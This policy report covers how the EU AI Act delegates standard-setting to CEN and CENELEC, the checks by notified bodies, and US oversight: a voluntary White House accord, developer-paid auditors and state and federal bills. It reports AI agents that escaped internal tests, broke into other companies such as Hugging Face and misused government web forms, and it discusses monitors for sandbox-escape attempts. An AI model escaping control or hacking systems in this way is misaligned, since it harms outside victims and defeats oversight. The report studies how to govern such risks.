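The EU's Court of Justice set the basic limit on delegation in *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private organisations run a scheme that evened out scrap metal prices for steelmakers, including calculating how much each company owed. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill and won. The Court ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if it supervised their use. It could not delegate wide discretion, because that would pass political choices to people whom the treaty had not made responsible for them. The same doctrine limits the EU's ability to give an agency the power to recall an AI model.

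JTC 21 appears to have a good deal of discretion, since "acceptable" can mean many things. But the private bodies do not make the final decision, because their standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. Even then, following it is voluntary. This is a reasonable legal answer to concerns about their discretion, but it depends on how much control the Commission really has. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the law and the drafters followed the proper procedure.

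The second case, *James Elliott* (2016), concerned a cracked youth centre in Dublin. James Elliott Construction, an Irish company, had built it on crushed stone that contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The company sued the supplier, and the dispute involved a harmonised European standard for that kind of stone. The Court of Justice ruled that the standard was part of EU law, so the Court could interpret it even though CEN had written it. The Court also stressed that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail and confirm that the final drafts comply with its request.

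If a rejected job applicant sues over a hiring tool, a national court could ask the EU's judges what a harmonised AI standard means. This lets people outside the standards committee challenge a company's reading of the standard, but only after the tool is in use and only if someone can afford to sue.

After the judgment, the Commission wrote guidance for officials who review standards. Seven Commission officials are now registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that handles regulation and compliance. They attend meetings, explain the Act and warn the drafters about problems, but do not write the standards. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it needed about a dozen people, a lot for an office with so few specialists.

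The third case concerned free access to standards, which CEN and CENELEC's national members sell. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused because of copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled that people's interest in free access to the law outweighed the commercial interest. The Commission therefore has to give people access to harmonised standards that have legal effect.

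The Commission interprets this judgment narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the public has no overriding right to see drafts, minutes or lists of participants. It said it would have to refuse to release preparatory documents because publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Although the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail, it also said that it did not hold the minutes or know which organisations employed the experts drafting the standards.

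Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. In a letter she signed in April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she agreed that the Court had ordered access only to finished standards, but pointed out that it had not decided whether the public might also have a right to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her powers cover EU institutions but not private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, so she can influence them only through the Commission, which can decline to act.

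### Who makes the value choices

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the proposed Act's reliance on standards. They argued that much of the real rule-making would take place in the standards bodies, leaving choices about values to private organisations that had little experience with fundamental rights and that Parliament could not overrule.

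The draft on risk management partly supports them, but it passes many of the choices on to developers. Each developer, rather than JTC 21, decides how much discrimination its hiring tool may produce. This weakens accountability in one respect. If the committee set a limit, everyone could read and criticise it, and it would be the same for every company. A developer's own limit is in its internal files, which an authority can ask to see but a job applicant usually cannot. The code of practice for models has the same weakness.

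The committee still makes less obvious value choices, such as which parts of a standard are binding. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which works well for injuries but is harder to apply to rights. A company might conclude that its tool discriminates rarely enough to be acceptable, but anyone the tool unlawfully rejects has a claim, however rare the error. The draft discusses such problems in an annex on fundamental rights. But the committee labelled the annex "informative", meaning it is guidance, not a requirement, so a developer could probably ignore it and still claim the presumption.

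Parliament, like any member state, can file a formal objection to a standard that the Commission has cited, but it has no veto. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, so it reviews its own earlier decision.

The best evidence against the critics is a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Large American companies wanted JTC 21 to use it for quality management, and its editor worked for Microsoft, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources. The standard deals with risks to the organisation that uses it, and one expert warned that its definition of risk would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for the AI Act, and JTC 21 wrote its own. The dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year, but public control prevailed. The later draft on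 risk management also explicitly excludes risks to organisations.

That control worked because the conflict with the Act was plain. The Commission would find it harder to challenge a permissive limit or a weak test, because the Act says only "acceptable" or "appropriate". The objection is therefore strongest where the Act is least specific. Lawmakers could answer part of it without writing technical rules themselves, for example by requiring developers to publish their limits or to consult the people a system affects.

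The Commission defends the companies' role mainly by citing their expertise. Drafters need to know what developers can measure, and companies are the main users of the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replies that such a rule would exclude every company that makes AI systems. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest but not to requiring disclosure, because an engineer from IBM could contribute just as much if the public knew who employed her.

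The other main defence is trade law. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement, governments generally have to base their technical rules on international standards where these exist. This allows a company in South Korea to build one product for many markets. The rule also gives an advantage to companies that work on international standards, because more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in 2024 closely resembled international ones. But governments can depart from an international standard that is ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and protecting fundamental rights probably counts as one. Trade law does not justify secrecy either. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) names transparency as one of the WTO's principles for standards.

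Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request for standards, deliver them late, or do not deal properly with fundamental rights in them. The Commission would have to consult the Act's advisory forum and get the approval of a committee of member states. A developer that followed the specifications would get the same presumption of conformity, while one that did not would have to show that its own methods were at least equivalent.

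Common specifications would answer several of the complaints. They would be free to read, and it would be clear which institution had written them. The Commission could also set a limit that companies dislike. But it would need people who know how to test hiring tools, medical devices and power grids, and it has few. In February 2026, it said it was not planning common specifications "at this stage", although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance is quicker to write but gives developers no presumption of conformity. The Commission would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

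The threat of common specifications might be more useful than the specifications themselves. If the Commission can write its own specifications in place of their standards, CEN and CENELEC have a reason to work faster and accept its criticism. The threat is weak, though, if they know the Commission lacks the staff to write them.

### Who checks the product

Standards also affect who has to check a system before it goes on sale.

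| Type of system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Most stand-alone systems, such as hiring or credit-scoring tools | The developer |
| Biometric systems, if the developer fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever checks the product under its own law, often a notified body |

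When a developer checks its own compliance, it compares its quality management and technical documents with the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark to indicate to buyers that the product meets EU rules. American carmakers certify their own vehicles in a similar way, but NHTSA writes the standards they must meet.

A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state authorises to certify products. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) uses the example of software that infers emotions from people's faces, which is a type of biometric system. The developer of such software can avoid an outside check only by applying the European technical standards. If those standards are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has not written common specifications, developers of these systems will all need a notified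 body at about the same time. When police, immigration or asylum authorities plan to use a biometric system, a public authority does the notified body's work.

The Act requires a notified body to be independent of the developer, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It must not design, sell or use the systems it assesses, or give advice that would compromise its judgement. A national notifying authority approves and monitors notified bodies, and may not sell such assessments itself. Notified bodies issue certificates that last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four years for other systems. They can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements.

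The developer chooses the notified body and pays its fee, so a strict body may lose customers to a lenient one. The auditors that developers hire under the White House accord have a similar conflict of interest. The Act requires lower fees for smaller companies, in proportion to their size and market, but does not set prices.

Such a check failed in the case of the French company PIP, which sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone although the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality system. PIP had hidden the silicone from the inspectors. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though it had to act on signs of a problem. The EU has since required surprise audits for medical devices. An AI developer could deceive an assessor more easily than PIP did, for instance by changing the software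 after the test.

National market surveillance authorities check products that are already on sale. They can demand documents and training data, and the source code if other methods have not been enough. They can order a developer to fix or withdraw a system, and can act against one that follows every standard but still endangers people. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is normally the same as for developers of general-purpose models. The data protection authority or a similarly independent body does this job for most biometric systems that the police use, and financial supervisors usually do it for AI in banks.

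The Act requires these authorities to work independently and without bias, and requires governments to give them enough money and staff. Even so, an authority may find it hard to investigate a hiring tool. NHTSA can buy a car and crash it, but to find out whether a hiring tool treats women fairly, officials need realistic applications and a way to tell which applicants were qualified. The developer's test records will often be the best evidence available, so the quality of the standard the developer followed in testing still matters years after the sale.

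Many governments were late in setting up this part of the system. They had to appoint authorities and name a single contact point for the Commission by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing that 第一财经 cites. Some of the other 19 may have appointed authorities without notifying the Commission, so the figure does not show how many had none. The new dates give governments until December 2027 to prepare for most high-risk systems.

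Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to one of these authorities without proving personal harm. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not guarantee that it will investigate a particular one. A person who gets no answer has to rely on national law, which may offer an appeal to a court or an ombudsman.

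## The White House accord and auditors hired by developers

The leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies have promised to hire auditors for their AI, but no law requires the audits and no public authority approves the auditors. Both safeguards apply when a company needs a certificate from a European notified body, though the company still chooses and pays the body.

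### Four promises on one page

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not sign. The text fills a single page, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of it. Each company promises to:

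1. monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator check the controls as well
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports

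The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord states that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that some signatories already did several of these things. Four signatories have also signed the safety chapter of the EU code of practice, which requires outside testing. The accord therefore probably adds most for Meta and Nvidia, which have not signed that chapter. The accord also clearly covers models in training. This is useful because the agents that attacked other companies in 2026 escaped from internal tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to such tests.

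Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still be able to enforce it, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a company that advertised an audit it never had. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

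### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to deal with the companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's "AI czar", chairs it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. The announcement did not mention CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). None of the accord's four commitments gives a role to CAISI, which does the government's unclassified testing.

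The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, including "model control and accountability". Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The White House said the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

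By then the force had already made its first demand. In late September Anthropic had discovered that models it was testing had misused government and other systems. One had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department web form, but the department processed none of them. Police in Philadelphia had received a false tip about a murder. On 9 October the force's leaders told all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. Their full statement, in which they said reporting "is not optional", appears in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

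The statement cites no law and sets no penalty. It appeals to national security and to a "memorandum of understanding" that Trump had obtained from the leading developers, which presumably means the accord. But none of the accord's four commitments mentions reporting incidents to the government, and most AI companies never signed it.

The demand is broader than Europe's rules but legally much weaker. The American statement covers any incident involving a company's models, while the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so 20 unprocessed visa applications might not count. The EU code also sets deadlines in days, which are easier to apply than "immediately", especially when a company is still finding out what its model did. Michael is building a reporting system for the force, which may settle some of these details.

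Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. The June ban on Anthropic's models showed that ignoring the demand would be risky for a company. But Anthropic told the government about the visa applications before the demand existed, so its report isn't evidence that the demand works.

### Deadlines for December and January

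The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it owns. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House's statement on what the task force and the companies agreed.

| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
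| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public roadmap, with a timetable, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members, which the company will only "aim to" hold on time | 31 January 2027 |

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That is fair, since a company without an auditor in January will have visibly missed a date it agreed to. But the deadline for hiring auditors awkwardly falls a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check. The board committees are due to review compliance by the day of that second deadline, when the auditors may have reported little or nothing.

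Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive a damning report in 2028 and still have met every deadline. The published commitments also do not specify how often audits should take place, what happens after a bad one, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results.

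### What makes an audit trustworthy

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to go easy on it. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the way they paid the auditors.

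Under the accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and can presumably replace one it dislikes. The accord requires the auditor to be "independent", but its four commitments do not define independence, and Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors. An auditor might own shares in the developer or hope to sell it other services. The companies could fix much of this by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. Some proposed US laws would have the government license private evaluators.

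An auditor's access matters as much as its independence. If a company claims to monitor every agent it tests, an auditor who sees only written policies can confirm that a monitoring policy exists, but one who can run a misbehaving agent without warning the staff can check whether an alarm goes off and whether anyone responds. The UK's AISI might have benefited from such a test before its accident in July.

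Auditors also need to see internal messages and talk to staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other systems. Duball writes that the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. An auditor who received only the final test results would probably have missed this. The accord's commitments do not mention a right to see emails, unreleased models or records of past incidents.

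An auditor also needs a standard to judge against. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If it designs a monitor to catch 80% of attempts to escape a sandbox and the monitor catches 82%, the controls are working as intended, although nearly one attempt in five goes unnoticed. A useful audit would also assess whether 80% was good enough. An "evaluator", which the accord allows as an alternative to an auditor, might be more likely to consider this, because evaluators usually test the model itself.

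The companies plan to write common standards, and Clayton may let them set up a self-regulatory organisation to do so, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton knows this model from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, and the SEC has to approve most of its rules. Both powers rest on a statute. An AI version could write standards without a statute, but it would struggle to punish a company, because the company could leave.

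Private standards already exist. Deutscher mentions a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives from large American firms. Auditing against a published standard would at least let outsiders compare companies' results, though AI companies helped write this one too.

Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Outside directors can be tougher than the company's managers and have the authority to make them act. But Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace a director who presses him too hard. OpenAI has had a safety committee on its board since 2024, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face. A committee also owes its loyalty to the company, but many of the people a dangerous model could harm have no connection with the company.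 None of the four commitments requires a company to show the report to the government or the public.

The accord does not make anyone liable for a false report. A developer could sue its auditor for breach of contract, but it has little reason to complain about a report that was too favorable. American courts have generally been reluctant to let third parties sue an auditor for negligence, so a company in Hugging Face's position would struggle to do so. Investors may be better protected. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are publicly traded, and Anthropic is preparing to go public. If one of them misled its shareholders about an auditor's findings, securities law would apply.

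People can also sue the developer directly, and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the only way to reduce the risks was to combine robust liability and regulation with an end to the race between developers. Lawsuits can make companies take audits more seriously, because ignoring an auditor's warning would look bad in court. But they may also make companies prefer auditors who put few warnings in writing.

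### How Boeing checked its own aircraft

American aviation shows what can happen when a public body delegates its checks to the company it oversees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check every part itself, so the law lets it authorise private individuals and companies to do some of the work. By the time Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees could act for the FAA. Boeing picked them and paid their salaries, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff supervised them.

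The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. By then the FAA had delegated most of the plane's certification plans to Boeing.

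In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged that the result would have been catastrophic. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but it found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived possible undue pressure.

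Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Delegation was one cause, but a public body can also make a bad decision with the right information, as the FAA did after the first crash. Its own analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

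Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each new employee who will act for it, and those employees can talk to the agency directly. A supervisor who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers have to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and before the agency delegates the work, it has to check certain assumptions about how pilots will react.

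Congress kept delegation because the FAA still could not do all the work itself. An expert panel that the Act created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members through decisions about pay and furloughs.

The accord is better than the arrangement at Boeing in one respect, because its external auditors will work for a separate firm, but it is weaker in most others. The FAA had public safety standards, could demand information and could ground a plane. The accord gives no agency any of these powers over AI models. No official has a duty to listen to an auditor who comes under pressure from a developer, and a manager who applies the pressure faces no penalty under the accord. Boeing's employees failed to pass on what they knew to a regulator, and the accord does not require auditors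 to report anything to one.

### The case for the accord

Supporters of the accord can point first to its speed, since a modest audit in 2027 may prevent more harm than a thorough one in 2030. The companies agreed on deadlines about nine weeks after signing. European standards bodies had finished only one of the main standards for the AI Act three years after the Commission asked for them. Congress was not close to acting. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that consensus had been "elusive" and that new technology had made the proposals of an earlier House task force obsolete.

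Another argument for letting the companies lead is that they have the expertise. Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it "very hard" to examine such complex models. Developers do know their models best, and any good system of controls will depend on that knowledge. But hiring external auditors would be pointless if outsiders could not examine a model, and experience suggests that they can when they have enough access. AISI examines models regularly, and METR and Redwood Research have analysed the Hugging Face break-in.

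Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. Basu (2026) points out in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord's reference to future laws leaves room for tougher federal rules. The first audits could help lawmakers write those rules by showing what auditors need to see and how much the work costs. They would also help train the many auditors a future law would need.

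A voluntary scheme can also become a reason not to pass a law. David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, welcomed the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Trump still opposes federal legislation. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that Trump's resistance to binding requirements appeared to be weakening. The report based this partly on the demand for incident reports, which is weak evidence of a change because there is no penalty for ignoring it.

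Any of the six companies could help make the accord a real first step by letting CAISI choose the company's auditor, giving the auditor the right to contact the government directly, and publishing the findings with only the dangerous details removed. It could do all this without a law or the agreement of the other five.

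## US laws and bills that would put oversight on a legal footing

The White House accord leaves binding rules for later, but California and New York have already passed some. Both states make developers report to a public office, though neither office can stop a release. Several bills in Congress would go further, and the leading one would also override much of the two states' rules.

### What California and New York can demand

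California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict law that relies on disclosure and has been in force since January 2026.

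California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

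Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the office, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly (2025). If the threat is imminent, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. But SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company probably did not have to report the break-in on that ground.

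The Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes, can read these reports but cannot demand a model or inspect a company's records. From January 2027 it must publish an annual summary that leaves out the companies' names. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, which should produce more tips.

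New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to bring it closer to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can issue regulations, keeps a register of large developers and must report publicly each year. These powers and duties make it closer to a regulator than its Californian counterpart, though neither can block a model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such rules by the think tank CSIS, lists RAISE as one of the few without whistleblower protection.

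### The Senate's proposals

On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, both Democrats, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A public body would therefore write the standards, as NHTSA does for cars. CAISI, which is in the same department, has no statutory basis and can only give advice.

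The maximum penalty would be $250,000 per violation per day. A single 30-day violation would cost at most $7.5 million, which is less than two hours of revenue for a company with annual sales of $40 billion. The bill would therefore have the most effect on a company that broke several standards at once or feared the publicity.

Five days after introducing the bill, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner probably expected this, since senators rarely agree to pass such a new and contested bill without debate.

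In July Warner had taken a different approach, proposing a bill that would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The bill would make the voluntary classified review mandatory. An older Senate bill, S. 2938, would bar developers from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Congress.wiki gives its minimum fine as $1 million a day.

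Senators from both parties also tried to write a bill together. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft included a duty of care for developers, a government power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by late September.

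### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. They drew it from a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. ArcaMax reports that the draft would also have put CAISI into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not mention CAISI and would give the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote.

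| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Under secretary of commerce |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly for large developers, with a licensed verifier as well for the largest |
| Who can block a model | Nobody | Nobody | Secretary of commerce |
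| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

FRONTIER counts any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, even if no one is hurt, so it would probably cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. But it defines a frontier model by the same threshold as SB 53, 10²⁶ calculations, which the under secretary could raise but not lower. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with fewer calculations, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

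The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has four steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
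3. The secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it after making a new finding.
4. The company can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. Anyone who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill also makes such an order the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A ban like the one on Anthropic's models in June would be unenforceable if officials based it on that ground, though they might cite another, such as the danger of foreign espionage.

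These safeguards mainly protect developers. The bill gives nobody outside the government a way to challenge a secretary who ignores a dangerous model. The under secretary, who would have the expertise, could only advise.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it contained policies the company had advocated since June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk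 within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the results of the evaluation.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds the draft much weaker than FRONTIER. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. To block a model, the department would have to make its case to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

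The judge would also have to consider how a ban would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of not banning the model. This omission may matter less than it seems, because the judge would already have to find an imminent risk of mass harm before banning a model.

FRONTIER's order is better than going to court first when a danger is truly imminent, because the restriction applies while the two sides argue. If the government had to go to court first, the model could stay in use while a judge who owes the government's experts no deference chose between them and the company's experts, on a subject where AISI and Anthropic have disagreed after studying the same model. Going to court first does have advantages, because a judge might have stopped the June ban on Anthropic's models,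 and courts can act within a day in an emergency. Under FRONTIER, the wait for a judge is 45 days, a large part of a frontier model's commercial life. Congress could fix that by letting a court review provisional orders within a week or so.

The draft has some advantages over FRONTIER. Hashim praises its provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

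Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints, but did not specifically commit to licensing evaluators or dropping the court test.

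### From regulatory markets to licensed verifiers

FRONTIER's licences come from an older idea. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield looked for a way round a familiar problem. Governments have the authority to regulate AI but lack the expertise, while companies have the expertise but not the public's interests at heart. Their solution was a market in regulation:

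1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious crashes for self-driving cars, but does not say how to achieve it.
2. Private firms apply for a licence to act as regulators by showing that their methods would produce that outcome.
3. Developers have to hire a licensed firm but can choose which one.
4. The government monitors the results, and can suspend or revoke a firm's licence if its clients miss the target.

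The firms would compete for clients, which should push them to find cheaper and better ways to reach the target. They could also pay higher salaries than a government agency can.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, turned the idea into a bill, SB 813, in 2025. In its original form, the attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify developers and could have revoked their licences. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries or damage that their models caused. That would have been a strong incentive to take part, but victims might have lost their compensation if a developer was certified by mistake.

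FRONTIER would require verification for developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI and earned more than $5 billion over three years. A verifier would first submit its tests and methods to the under secretary for approval. It would then get access to a developer's records, systems and staff, and report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the verifier another seven to judge whether that was enough. The developer would also have to publish a redacted version of the report. A verifier could not order a change, but it would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

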